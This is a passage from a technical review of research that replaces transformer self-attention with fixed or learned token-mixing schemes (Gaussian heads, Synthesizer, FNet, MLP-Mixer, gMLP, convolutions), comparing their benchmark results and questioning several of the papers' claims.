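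### How much self-attention was worth in the first place

The English–Romanian model with no self-attention still scored 27.0, compared with 33.0 for the full model. Its encoder is only a stack of feed-forward networks, which transforms each source token independently. Its decoder predicts each word from the last word it generated, that word's position and the source information it receives through cross-attention.

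A replacement's recovery share is the part of this gap that it closes. With Gaussian heads, the English–Romanian model scores 32.9, so the share is (32.9 − 27.0) / (33.0 − 27.0), or 98%. On the small English–German task, removing self-attention lowered the score further, from 30.0 to 22.8, and even indexing recovers 97% of that loss. Local mixing therefore improves these models a great deal, and learned attention almost always added less than a point to that. The feed-forward networks probably contribute too, because removing them hurt the Gaussian model more than the ordinary one.

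However, both datasets are fairly small, and You and colleagues did not run the control on English–French, where the Gaussian heads lost the most. If self-attention added 6 points there too, a loss of 1.2 would mean the Gaussian heads recovered 80% of that gain.

### Speed and memory

Fixed weights brought only modest savings in time and memory. In the standard architecture, hard-coding all twelve self-attention layers removes about 6.3 million query and key parameters. On English–Romanian, You and colleagues found that translation speed rose by 6%, from 26.8 to 28.4 sentences per second. The largest training batch that fitted on the graphics card grew by 17%, from 9,200 to 10,800 tokens. With the smaller English–German model, the gains were 2% and 7%.

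The model with no self-attention translated 30.1 sentences per second, 12% more than the ordinary transformer. Even a replacement for self-attention that required no computation could not have been faster on the same hardware and code. Most of the remaining time and memory goes to the large feed-forward networks, which none of these changes alter.

Weiqiu You and colleagues suggest that a more specialised implementation or different hardware might bring larger gains. Zeng and colleagues reported up to 23.6% faster decoding with their learned tables, which also avoid queries and keys. But they used different hardware and software, so the difference may not be due to the tables.

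### Errors that BLEU can miss

You et al. also tested their English-to-German models on LingEval97, the contrastive test that Raganato et al. had used for subject-verb agreement. Sennrich (2016) generated the test's roughly 97,000 pairs automatically in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* The table gives the size of some of the error categories and the two models' accuracy on each.

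| Error in the wrong translation | Pairs | Learned | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb does not agree with subject | 35,105 | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Wrong particle for a separable verb | 2,450 | 74.7% | 72.7% |
| *Nicht* ("not") missing | 2,919 | 94.0% | 91.4% |
| *Kein* ("no") replaced with *ein* ("a") | 538 | 91.4% | 88.3% |
| *Nicht* added | 1,297 | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| *Ein* replaced with *kein* | 10,219 | 94.8% | 96.7% |

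The clearest sign that local attention reduces accuracy is in subject-verb agreement. The Gaussian model scored only 1.7 points lower than the learned one overall, but that represents about 600 pairs, and the gap grows with the distance between the subject and the verb. Some decline in accuracy with distance is normal. In Sennrich's tests of older, recurrent translation systems, the best of the three single models fell from 95.2% for adjacent words to 90.7% for words more than 15 apart.

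Missing negation produced the largest drops of any category, 3.1 points for *kein* and 2.6 for *nicht*. The drop for *kein* amounts to only about 17 pairs and could partly be chance, while the drop for *nicht* amounts to about 76. These errors are serious because, as Sennrich points out, a single word can reverse the meaning of a translation while barely changing its score on metrics based on word overlap. He also found that missing negation was the hardest error type for the older systems, so the Gaussian heads made an existing weakness slightly worse.

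The Gaussian model was better than the learned one at rejecting a *kein* that should have been *ein*. You and colleagues do not explain this. The Gaussian model may lean more towards *ein* whatever the source sentence contains. *Ein* is much more common, as the sizes of the two categories show, and a preference for it would raise accuracy on added negation and lower it on missing negation. The scores for *nicht* fit this explanation less well, since accuracy on added *nicht* hardly changed.

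Comparisons between the two models are more reliable than their absolute scores. On agreement between a German article and its noun, the learned model scored 54.2% and the Gaussian one 53.5%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. Sennrich's older systems all scored above 93% on this category. Something in the later test setup probably lowered the scores, so the two models' similar results are not evidence that Gaussian heads preserve this kind of agreement.

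You et al. divided the WMT14 English–German test set into five groups by sentence length and found that the loss in BLEU was roughly constant across them. This is compatible with the agreement result, because a long sentence can consist mostly of short-range relationships. The distance between particular words is a better test of local attention than sentence length.

They also scored each sentence in the small English–German dataset by its proportion of "off-diagonal" tokens, meaning tokens whose largest attention weight in the ordinary transformer fell at least two positions away. The Gaussian model outperformed the learned one on sentences with few such tokens. Its small lead on this dataset therefore comes partly from sentences where the learned heads were already attending to nearby words, and where hard-coding that pattern lost very little.

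## Synthesizer: attention weights learned without comparing tokens

Weiqiu You and colleagues chose their bell curves by hand. Zeng and colleagues learned the numbers during training instead, and lost less translation quality on English–French. Yi Tay and colleagues at Google Research also learned the weights in *Synthesizer*, which they first posted in 2020 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2021. They tested the idea on translation, language modelling, summarisation and dialogue. The abstract reports that random attention matrices "surprisingly perform quite competitively". However, most of these matrices are random only at the start of training, and the ones that stayed random did much worse.

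### Where the scores come from

All the variants compute softmax(S) V, as ordinary attention does, where S is the head's table of scores. An ordinary head computes S as QKᵀ / √d, while the variants get S in other ways. Below, m is the length of a token's vector (512 in the translation models) and N is the length of the longest text the model can handle (256 tokens).

The Dense variant passes each token's vector xᵢ through a small two-step network, which produces that token's row of scores:

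sᵢ = W₂ ReLU(W₁xᵢ + b₁) + b₂

W₁ is an m × m matrix, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W₂ turns the result into N numbers, one for each position in the text. In the earlier four-token example, the network might give the last token the scores [0, 0, 2, 0]. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.71 for the third token and 0.10 for each of the others, and the head outputs 5.6.

These scores can change if the last token changes, but in the first layer a different token in the third position can't affect them. In higher layers, xᵢ already contains information from other tokens, so the row can respond to them indirectly, but the head still can't check whether the token at a given position is a good match. The scores also refer to absolute positions, such as the 14th token, not distances. To attend to the previous token, the network has to compute the current token's position from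 its vector and put the highest score one place earlier.

The Random variant has no such network. Each head has a trainable N × N table R, and S = R for every text. Tay and colleagues say in a footnote that they "were not expecting this variation to work at all". Another version, called Fixed, leaves R at its random initial values.

Two factorised forms use fewer parameters. Factorised Random sets S = R₁R₂ᵀ, where R₁ and R₂ each have N rows and only k columns, with k = 8 in most experiments. The score for two positions is the dot product of the first position's row in R₁ and the second's row in R₂. Queries and keys are multiplied in the same way, but these rows belong to positions rather than tokens. In Factorised Dense, the network produces two short lists whose lengths multiply to N, such as 8 and 32. It repeats each list to length N and multiplies the two entry by entry.

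| Variant | What the scores depend on | Parameters for the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | Both tokens | 2m² per layer |
| Dense | The receiving token | m² + mN |
| Factorised Dense | The receiving token | m² + m(a + b), where ab = N |
| Trained random | Positions only | N² per head |
| Factorised Random | Positions only | 2Nk per head |
| Frozen random | Positions only | None |

In the translation models, a full trained table saves no parameters. One table has 256 × 256 = 65,536 numbers, so the eight heads in a layer need 524,288, as many as the query and key matrices they replace. The model has 67 million parameters in total with either method. A factorised table needs 4,096 numbers per head, which reduces the total to 61 million.

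### The maximum length

Ordinary attention can compute a score for any pair of tokens, but if the table R has 256 rows, it has no weights for token 257. Tay and colleagues therefore set a maximum length in advance and cut R down to fit each batch of shorter texts. They don't consider the maximum length a problem, because learned positional encodings were already common and have the same limit.

The comparison is fair for the limit, but the two methods need different numbers of parameters. A learned positional encoding needs one vector per position, while R needs one number for every pair of positions in every head. For texts of 4,096 tokens, the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model would need 1.6 billion numbers in total, while the rest of the network has 61 million. Tay and colleagues suggest learning a smaller set of scores and repeating it to cover the full length, but leave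 this for future work. Li and colleagues later avoided the problem by storing one number for each absolute position and one for each distance, so a table's storage grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Another weakness of a full table is that the model has to learn each row separately. A hand-written previous-token head follows one rule at all positions. In R, the rows for tokens 20 and 21 share no parameters, so training has to learn the same rule twice. A 30-token sentence uses only the top left corner of the table, 900 of its 65,536 numbers (1.4%), so in translation the rows for late positions get little training. This should matter less in the language-modelling experiments, where Tay and colleagues packed the text into sequences of 256 tokens.

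### Translation and language modelling

The translation models learned from the WMT14 datasets. The language models learned from LM1B, the One Billion Word benchmark.

| Model | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | LM1B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 27.67 | 41.57 | 38.21 |
| Dense | 27.43 | 41.39 | 40.88 |
| Factorised Dense | 27.32 | 41.57 | 41.20 |
| Trained random | 27.27 | 41.12 | 40.60 |
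| Factorised Random | 27.30 | 41.12 | 42.40 |
| Frozen random | 23.89 | 38.31 | 50.52 |

Trained random attention lost 0.40 BLEU on German and 0.45 on French. The French loss is much smaller than the 1.2 points You and colleagues lost with bell curves on the same language pair and close to what Zeng and colleagues lost with learned tables, although the experiments used different code.

The variants should be compared with the rerun of the standard model in the table's first row, because it was trained and scored the same way they were. Tay and colleagues also list the scores that Vaswani and colleagues published for their standard model in 2017, which were 27.30 on German and 38.10 on French. Compared with those scores, trained random attention would seem to do about as well as the standard model on German, and frozen random attention would seem to do better on French.

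Computing a separate row for each token helped very little. Dense beat trained random attention by 0.16 BLEU on German and 0.27 on French, but was slightly worse on LM1B, where it used a somewhat smaller model. Tay and colleagues also tried replacing the Dense network with convolutions, gates and narrower networks, which all scored between 27.43 and 27.72 on English–German, so the design of the network hardly mattered.

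All of the translation models kept ordinary cross-attention. In most cases, Tay and colleagues could not replace it with anything simpler. The LM1B models have no cross-attention, so only the fixed tables move information between tokens. In these models, trained random attention raised perplexity by 6%.

In Tay and colleagues' results on LM1B, the Random models' perplexity is higher than the ordinary transformer's by 2.39 points with the full table and 4.19 with the factorised one, although they describe the models as "within 1-2 PPL points" of it. None of the variants without query-key scores came within 2 points. Some of the gap may come from model size, since the ordinary transformer has 70 million parameters and the trained Random model has 58 million.

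In the Synthesizer experiment on C4, a large collection of web text, models fill in missing stretches of text. Trained random attention did worse than the ordinary transformer despite having more parameters, 254 million against 223 million, so size can't explain the gap. The random version is larger because the maximum length of 512 makes every table four times as big. Its log perplexity was 1.972, against 1.865 for the transformer, but the log scale makes the difference look smaller than it is. If the logs are natural, as is usual for a training loss, the perplexities are about 7.2 and 6.5, a difference of 11%. The random version did worse but completed 9% more training steps per second.

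### Trained and frozen random tables

Random attention performed much worse with frozen tables than with trained ones. Freezing the tables lowered the English–German score by 3.38 BLEU and raised perplexity on LM1B by nearly 10 points. Compared with ordinary attention, perplexity was 32% higher with frozen tables and 6% higher with trained ones.

Training the table closed 89% of the gap between frozen and ordinary attention on German, 86% on French and 81% on LM1B. These percentages are not directly comparable with the recovery shares for the Gaussian heads, because a frozen table still mixes tokens. Tay and colleagues did not report a model with self-attention removed altogether, so it is unknown how much self-attention contributes to these scores in total.

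The larger number of trainable parameters does not explain why models with trained tables outperform those with frozen ones. Factorised Random is the same size as the frozen model to the nearest million, at 61 million parameters for translation and 53 million for language modelling. It scored 27.30 BLEU in translation, against 23.89 for the frozen model, and reached a perplexity of 42.40 in language modelling, against 50.52. Training a few thousand numbers per head was enough to produce most of the improvement over frozen tables.

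A frozen head can fail in two ways, depending on how widely its starting scores vary. If the scores are small, such as [0.10, −0.05, 0.02, −0.08], softmax produces weights of about 0.28, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.23. The values 2, 4, 6 and 8 then give an output of 4.9, close to their plain average of 5. Every head computes nearly the same average, and the model loses almost all information about token positions.

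If the scores vary widely, each row concentrates on a few arbitrary positions. Token 20 might get most of its information from token 3, and token 21 from token 17. The rest of the layer has trouble using this information because the same value matrix and feed-forward network serve every position. They can learn to use the previous word, since "previous" means the same thing everywhere, but they can't easily learn a separate rule for each row of an arbitrary table.

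Tay and colleagues plotted the weights of their LM1B model and found that the random tables had developed a local window during training, similar to the ordinary transformer's but smoother. The model had no built-in preference for neighbouring tokens, and each row of a table had to learn the window separately. This is good evidence that the local patterns in hand-written attention reflect something useful in the text.

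The plots for translation are harder to interpret. The encoder weights were more uniform and lacked the clear window seen in the language model, and Tay and colleagues conclude that the model learns very different weights for different tasks. The plots show the lower layers midway through training, so the final weights may have been sharper. Taken at face value, the plots are slightly at odds with the experiments on hand-written encoders, where the previous-token head mattered most.

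A template can also work well without training, as the hand-written patterns of Raganato and colleagues did. Li and colleagues tested this more directly in language models by replacing a quarter of the heads with patterns fitted to those heads' average attention, then comparing frozen patterns with ones that continued to train. The extra training lowered perplexity by only 0.010% and made each update about 12% slower. Training therefore adds almost nothing to a table that starts out as a good summary of real attention, although it can greatly improve one that starts out arbitrary.

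How much an arbitrary table hurts performance also depends on how many heads use one. Li and colleagues compared five kinds of fixed pattern, including a control with random preferences for positions and distances. They found only small differences between the five when they replaced up to a quarter of the heads, and larger differences when they replaced more. A model can apparently compensate for a few bad patterns when most of its heads still compute ordinary attention, but the frozen model of Tay and colleagues had no ordinary self-attention heads.

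Having more templates helps too. Tay and colleagues varied the number of heads in small translation models with trained random attention:

| Heads | English–German | English–French | English–Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.43 | 34.12 | 18.67 |
| 8 | 20.88 | 34.92 | 20.28 |
| 32 | 21.72 | 36.01 | 20.52 |

A head with a fixed table has only one attention pattern, so a model that needs several patterns needs at least as many heads. Each extra head also adds a table of parameters, and Tay and colleagues did not separate the effect of having more patterns from the effect of having more parameters.

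### Summarisation, dialogue and classification

Removing query-key scores clearly hurt summarisation of news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset. ROUGE-L scores a summary by the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference summary, in order but not necessarily adjacent. The ordinary transformer scored 35.77, Dense 33.70 and trained random attention 33.10. Tay and colleagues suggest that comparisons between tokens are important for this task. This is plausible, because summarising involves finding the important sentences and recognising when several of them refer to the same thing, and neither depends on position alone.

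Dialogue gave the opposite result. On PersonaChat, a dataset of short conversations, the scores were:

| Model | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 3.20 | 13.38 | 5.89 | 18.94 |
| Trained random | 2.25 | 15.00 | 6.42 | 19.57 |
| Dense | 4.02 | 15.22 | 6.61 | 20.54 |

All four measures compare the model's reply with a reference reply. Dense scored best on all four. Trained random attention scored higher than ordinary self-attention on three and lower on BLEU-4, which counts matching sequences of up to four words. Tay and colleagues conclude that ordinary self-attention may be harmful for this task.

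That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The dataset is small, so the paper used a small model and trained it for only 20,000 steps, compared with 300,000 for summarisation. In translation, fixed patterns also beat learned heads on small datasets, but much of that advantage disappeared when other researchers trained the learned heads better. Better training may reduce the advantage here too. Overlap with a single reference is also a weak test of conversation, because a question such as "What do you do for fun?" has many good answers that share no words.

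For two classification tasks, the models trained from scratch for 10,000 steps. With Factorised Random tables, accuracy fell from 88.83% to 86.53% on news topics but rose from 81.34% to 83.39% on movie reviews. Whether a review is positive often depends on a few words, wherever they appear, so even a crude way of pooling the text can work well. Trained random attention did much worse on the GLUE and SuperGLUE benchmarks, where many tasks require comparing two texts.

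### Adding a table to ordinary attention

Tay and colleagues also combined learned tables with query-key scores. The two sets of scores are added before the softmax:

softmax(α₁R + α₂QKᵀ) V

The model learns α₁ and α₂, which sum to 1. The Dense scores can take the place of R in the same formula.

| Task | Ordinary attention | With trained random | With Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German (BLEU) | 27.67 | 28.47 | 27.57 |
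| English–French (BLEU) | 41.57 | 41.85 | 41.38 |
| Summarisation (ROUGE-L) | 35.77 | 35.95 | 36.02 |
| LM1B (perplexity, lower is better) | 38.21 | 40.05 | 37.27 |
| C4 (log perplexity, lower is better) | 1.865 | 1.849 | 1.832 |

The mixtures did better than ordinary transformers in seven of these ten results and worse in three, although the abstract of *Synthesizer* describes them as consistently better. Adding the random table raised perplexity on LM1B by nearly 2 points, and adding the Dense scores slightly lowered BLEU on both translation tasks. The mixtures also have more parameters, as many as 292 million against 223 million on C4.

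R adds the same number to the score for a given pair of positions in every text, so the mixture is ordinary attention with a learned positional bias. The gains may arise only because the ordinary model encodes position poorly.

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, provide the numbers to test this. They trained many transformer variants, including several from *Synthesizer*, under two positional schemes. One learns a vector for each absolute position. The other, relative attention, adds a learned number to each score according to the distance between the two tokens.

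With absolute positions, adding a random table lowered the loss on C4 from 1.865 to 1.849. Switching the ordinary model to relative attention instead lowered it to between 1.832 and 1.840, depending on the version. When the baseline already used relative attention and had a loss of 1.838, adding a random table raised the loss to 1.842 if the two parts were simply summed, and lowered it to 1.828 if they were combined with learned weights. For comparison, the ordinary model's loss varied by about 0.005 between five shorter runs. A better positional encoding therefore seems to provide most of the random table's benefit.

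The translation gain also disappeared. In *Synthesizer*, the random table had raised the English–German score by 0.80 BLEU. In the relative-attention models of Narang and colleagues, the baseline scored 26.62 and the two mixtures scored 26.43 and 26.39. Narang and colleagues still count two Synthesizer variants among the beneficial modifications, and some mixtures scored higher than the baseline on other tasks.

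### How well the results hold up elsewhere

The study by Narang and colleagues is only partly independent. Tay co-wrote it, and the experiments ran in the same codebase as much of the original work. Its C4 results with absolute positions match those in *Synthesizer* to the third decimal place for the ordinary model and all four variants with learned scores, and the training speeds match too. These are almost certainly the same runs, so they shouldn't count as a replication. Narang and colleagues themselves observe that the modifications that helped were often minor or came from the codebase they were using.

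The models with relative attention are a new test, and they separate the tasks sharply:

| Model | C4 loss | English–German BLEU | XSum ROUGE-2 | WebQuestions accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 1.838 | 26.62 | 17.78 | 23.02% |
| Dense | 1.962 | 26.63 | 14.27 | 16.14% |
| Trained random | 2.009 | 26.44 | 10.35 | 19.56% |

In XSum, the model summarizes a news article in one sentence, and ROUGE-2 counts the word pairs that the summary shares with a reference. WebQuestions tests factual knowledge, and the model has no documents to consult. The models for both tasks were first pretrained on C4, whereas the translation models were trained only on translations.

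Translation barely changed, which supports the original finding. Summarisation got much worse, with a larger drop than on CNN/Daily Mail. The increase in C4 loss corresponds to about 19% higher perplexity, compared with 11% under absolute positions.

Pretraining loss is a poor predictor of the drop in XSum performance. Narang and colleagues also trained a model whose decoder layers all share one set of weights. Its C4 loss was 2.082, slightly worse than that of trained random attention, yet it scored 16.13 on XSum, nearly 6 points higher than the random-attention model, which has no query-key scores.

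The size of the summarisation loss also depended, surprisingly, on the positional scheme. With absolute positions, trained random attention scored 15.39 on XSum, less than 2 points below the ordinary model's 16.94, whereas the drop with relative attention was more than 7 points. One possible reason is that token vectors carry no positional encoding in the relative setup. The fixed table can still move information by position, but the cross-attention and feed-forward networks have no direct indication of where each token stood.

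*An Attention Free Transformer* (2021) tests another replacement for attention outside that codebase, with Synthesizer as one of the baselines. The test uses enwik8, a benchmark where the model predicts Wikipedia text one character at a time. On sequences of 1,024 characters, the new model did slightly worse than an ordinary transformer and better than all the other variants, so Synthesizer again did worse than ordinary attention.

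*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise of Narang and colleagues with models of 1.2 and 3 billion parameters. By design, it covered newer modifications, so Synthesizer was not included, but one result is a reason for caution about the small gaps in loss on C4. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which scores each position separately, raised validation loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy on twelve tasks by 16 percentage points. Sigmoid attention still depends on the input, so this is not a test of fixed tables, but it shows that a change to attention can harm accuracy far more than one would expect from the loss.

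Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, came closer to the Random variant. They trained language models with about 500 million parameters on up to 15 billion tokens. They computed the queries and keys by running the same fixed sequence through the network for every input, but computed the values from the actual text. The fixed sequence consisted of random vectors in one version and the first 2,048 tokens of a web corpus in the other. The attention weights are therefore learned but the same for every input, as in trained random attention, but here the number of parameters does not grow with the maximum length.

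Both versions kept more than 92% of the ordinary model's average accuracy on seven language-understanding tasks. Random guessing would score about 39% on these tasks, so the 92% figure makes both versions look closer to the ordinary model than they are. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, both were about 2 points less accurate than a variant that computed its queries and keys from the input tokens.

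On WikiText, the version with random vectors had a perplexity of about 300,000, compared with 993.5 for a model with no mixing between tokens. Poor templates alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap, since the same version did much better than the no-mixing model on the accuracy tasks. Xue and colleagues take the overall pattern as evidence that input-specific attention weights help a model generalise, even where fixed weights preserve most of its accuracy.

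## Fixed mixing by Fourier transforms, convolutions and learned matrices

Trained random attention keeps the heads, values, softmax and output projection of ordinary attention. Other designs drop some or all of these parts but still mix tokens the same way for every text.

### FNet, a mixer with no parameters

*FNet* (Lee-Thorp, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) replaced every self-attention layer in BERT with a Fourier transform. Each output of a Fourier transform is a weighted sum of all the inputs, and the weights rise and fall like a wave of one frequency. The layer has no learned parameters, since it has no queries, keys, values or output projection.

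If a text has N tokens with d features each, and x(n, m) is feature m of token n, then feature l at position k becomes

y(k, l) = Σₙ Σₘ x(n, m) cos(2π(nk/N + ml/d))

with all four indices counted from 0. Lee-Thorp and colleagues compute this as two complex transforms, one along the sequence and one along the features, and keep the real part of the result.

The effect is easier to see with the sequence transform alone, which *FNetAR* (2021) describes as a transformer with a fixed attention matrix. For four tokens, and leaving out a constant factor, the rows of that matrix are:

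| Position | Weights on the four tokens |
|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Second | 1, 0, −1, 0 |
| Third | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Fourth | 1, 0, −1, 0 |

Suppose a feature has the values 8, 2, 1 and 5 in the four tokens. The first position receives their sum, 16, and the third receives 8 − 2 + 1 − 5 = 2. The second and fourth both receive 8 − 1 = 7, because their rows are identical.

The full version avoids this duplication because the transform over features gives each token an imaginary part b as well as a real part a. The second position then receives a₁ + b₂ − a₃ − b₄ and the fourth receives a₁ − b₂ − a₃ + b₄, so all four tokens contribute to both positions. Lee-Thorp and colleagues found the sequence-only version faster but less accurate, and its identical rows may partly explain the lower accuracy.

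These weights do not favour nearby tokens, unlike most of the successful templates so far. The table compares FNet with BERT and several controls, all of the same depth and width. The Linear model uses learned mixing matrices, and the Random model uses frozen random ones.

| Model | GLUE average | Hidden tokens guessed in pretraining | Training time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.3 | 68% | 305 ms |
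| FNet with two attention layers | 80.6 | 63% | 198 ms |
| Linear | 77.0 | 62% | 199 ms |
| FNet | 76.7 | 58% | 169 ms |
| Random | 56.6 | 26% | 182 ms |
| No mixing | 49.3 | 13% | 162 ms |

The abstract of *FNet* gives its GLUE score as 92% of BERT's, but even the model with no mixing reaches 59%. The recovery share is more informative, though it has to exclude the GLUE task STS-B, on which the model with no mixing failed. On the other tasks, FNet recovers 81% of what self-attention adds, and the Random model recovers 42%. An arbitrary template again does much worse than an orderly one, even though the orderly one here, the Fourier transform, has nothing to do with language.

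The gap between FNet and BERT is wider in pretraining than on GLUE. A larger FNet with 238 million parameters correctly guessed 63% of the hidden tokens, fewer than the 112-million-parameter BERT. On GLUE, this larger FNet reached 97% of the score of an equally deep and wide BERT, but Lee-Thorp and colleagues think it came this close probably because the larger BERT trained less stably.

FNet's performance relative to BERT varies across GLUE tasks. On movie-review sentiment, where fixed tables had already done well, FNet scored 95 and BERT 93. On QNLI, which asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question, FNet scored 80 and BERT 91.

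FNet trains 80% faster than BERT on GPUs with 512-token inputs, and takes 4% longer per batch than a model with no mixing. The Gaussian heads sped up translation much less, partly because they kept the value and output projections, which FNet removes.

To make the hybrid in the table, Lee-Thorp and colleagues put self-attention back into the last two of the 12 layers. This recovered more than half of the lost GLUE points, and the model still trained about 50% faster than BERT. In shorter runs, two attention layers at the top raised the share of hidden tokens guessed correctly from 48.6% to 52.6%, while two at the bottom raised it only to 49.7%. The fixed layers still contribute in such hybrids. When Xue and colleagues combined standard attention layers with simplified ones in language models, perplexity on WikiText was highest (worst) when the simplified layers did no mixing.

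### Learned matrices and gates

The Linear model resembles MLP-Mixer, an image classifier that Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021), in *MLP-Mixer*, built without attention. It cuts a picture into patches, typically 196 of them, and treats these as tokens. For each feature, it collects the values from all patches into a list x and computes

x + W₂ σ(W₁ x)

where σ is a non-linear function and W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices that all features share. (The formula omits a step that normalises x.)

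After pretraining on 300 million images, the largest MLP-Mixer classified 87.94% of ImageNet pictures correctly and ran 2.5 times as fast as a transformer of similar scale, which classified 88.55% correctly. When smaller versions of both were trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, the mixer's accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower.

In a later update to *Synthesizer*, Tay and colleagues point out that their trained random attention is a form of MLP-Mixer, because both multiply the sequence by a learned matrix. They note that, unlike MLP-Mixer, their method applies softmax to the matrix and has several heads. Another difference is that MLP-Mixer has a second matrix and a non-linear step between the two.

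In *Pay Attention to MLPs*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2021) tested both kinds of model on text by measuring perplexity on hidden words. BERT with relative positions scored 4.26. Removing everything that depended on content from its attention scores, which leaves a kind of trained random attention, raised perplexity to 5.64. MLP-Mixer scored 5.34.

Their own model, gMLP, came much closer, at 4.35. It splits each token's features into two halves, Z₁ and Z₂, and computes

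Z₁ ⊙ (W Z₂ + b)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The learned matrix W mixes Z₂ across positions and is the same for every text. Z₁ then acts as a gate on the result. If W copies a value of 6 from the previous token, a current token with 0.5 in its gate receives 3 and one with 0 receives nothing. A token can therefore reject what the template delivers, but it can't fetch something from another position instead.

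*Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) classes gMLP as a fixed mixer, in contrast to HyperMixer, where a second network generates the mixing weights from the input. That is accurate for W, but gMLP's gate depends on the input. Adding a gate without changing the model's size lowered perplexity from 5.14 to 4.53, which closed 69% of the gap to BERT. The remaining improvement came with the split into two halves and 10 million more parameters. Some of what fixed attention loses is therefore the ability to multiply features together, rather than to choose a source. The comparison with BERT isn't exact because gMLP was narrower and had three times as many layers.

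Liu and colleagues then added a single small attention head to gMLP's gates, with 64 dimensions in the base model and 128 in the large one, compared with 768 and 1,024 in BERT's attention.

| Task | BERT base | gMLP base | With small attention | BERT large | gMLP large | With small attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 93.8 | 94.2 | 93.4 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 85.6 | 83.7 | 85.9 | 87.0 | 86.2 | 88.4 |
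| Question answering (SQuAD 1.1) | 90.2 | 86.7 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 89.5 | 92.2 |
| Question answering (SQuAD 2.0) | 78.6 | 70.1 | 80.9 | 81.0 | 78.3 | 85.4 |

The small head helped most on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that can't be answered from the passage. It raised the base model's score by 10.8 points and the large model's by 7.1. It added about 2 points on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and nothing on sentiment. Liu and colleagues claim that the small head is enough to beat transformers on every language task they tried, but the base model with the head scored slightly below BERT on sentiment. Perplexity didn't predict these differences well. The base gMLP's perplexity was only 0.11 worse than BERT's, but it scored 8.5 points lower on SQuAD 2.0.

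A much larger gMLP, with 941 million parameters and no attention, scored 82.1 on SQuAD 2.0. The large BERT scored 81.0, but the gMLP was nearly three times its size.

### Lightweight and dynamic convolutions

When Liu and colleagues trained gMLP on text, its matrices always came close to Toeplitz form, in which all the entries along a diagonal are equal, so the weight between two tokens depends only on how far apart they are and in which direction. Forcing the matrices to be exactly Toeplitz did not affect quality. Such a matrix performs a convolution, as the three-token version of the Gaussian heads does, but its weights are learned and cover the whole text.

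Two years earlier, *Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2019) replaced the self-attention in translation models with learned convolutions over a limited window. In a lightweight convolution, each head learns one number for each place in the window, and softmax turns these numbers into weights. These weights, called the kernel, are the same at every position and for every text. With 16 heads and a window of seven tokens, a layer has 112 kernel weights, compared with 7.3 million in a standard convolution of the same width.

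A dynamic convolution instead computes the weights for the window by multiplying the current token's vector by a learned matrix. The kernel therefore changes from token to token but doesn't depend on the neighbours it weights. This is similar to the Dense variant of *Synthesizer*, except that each weight applies to a distance from the current token rather than an absolute position.

| Task | Self-attention | Lightweight | Dynamic |
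|---|---|---|---|
| English–German (BLEU) | 29.3 | 28.9 | 29.7 |
| English–French (BLEU) | 43.2 | 43.1 | 43.2 |
| German–English, small (BLEU) | 34.4 | 34.8 | 35.2 |
| Chinese–English (BLEU) | 23.8 | 24.3 | 24.4 |
| News summaries (ROUGE-L) | 36.35 | 36.51 | 36.73 |

The dynamic kernel beat the fixed one on all five tasks, by 0.1 to 0.8 BLEU in translation. The first two self-attention scores come from an earlier publication. Wu and colleagues also ran a more closely matched English–German comparison on validation data. Averaged over three runs, lightweight convolutions scored 26.6 BLEU, while dynamic convolutions and self-attention both scored 26.9. The scores varied by about 0.2 between runs, so the difference is small. All of these models kept ordinary cross-attention.

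The advantage of dynamic kernels did not hold in the C4 experiment in *Synthesizer*. Letting the kernel depend on the current token worsened log perplexity from 1.972 with lightweight convolutions to 2.040 with dynamic ones.

On summarisation, lightweight convolutions slightly outperformed the self-attention they replaced, even though they don't compare tokens. This casts some doubt on the suggestion by Tay and colleagues that trained random attention did worse on this dataset because the task needs such comparisons. Random attention may have done worse because *Synthesizer* used tables tied to absolute positions, but the two studies also used different training setups, and Wu and colleagues cut the articles to 400 tokens.

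### Negative weights, shared weights and longer texts

The designs differ on three points that could affect what a fixed mixer can do.

| Design | Negative weights | Same weights at every position | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained random attention | No | No | Up to the size of the table |
| FNet | Yes | No | Any length, but the weights change |
| MLP-Mixer | Yes | No | Only after resizing the matrices |
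| gMLP on text | Yes | Yes | Up to the size of the matrix |
| Lightweight convolution | No | Yes | Any length |
| Dynamic convolution | No | No, each token sets its own | Any length |

Negative weights let a layer subtract one token from another, which a weighted average can't do. Multi-head attention can still subtract tokens through its output projection. If one head copies the current token and another copies the previous one, the projection can subtract the second from the first. MLP-Mixer applies the same matrices to every feature, so it has no second head to subtract and probably needs negative weights more.

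Wu and colleagues replaced the softmax in dynamic convolutions with a rescaling that allows negative weights. The model scored 26.8 BLEU, against 26.9 with softmax and 26.7 when they applied the same rescaling to the weights' absolute values. Training failed when they left the weights unscaled, so controlling the weights' size mattered more than controlling their sign.

Giving each position its own weights seems to add little in text. The C4 model with lightweight convolutions exactly matched trained random attention while using 30 million fewer parameters. The Toeplitz result for gMLP also supports this.

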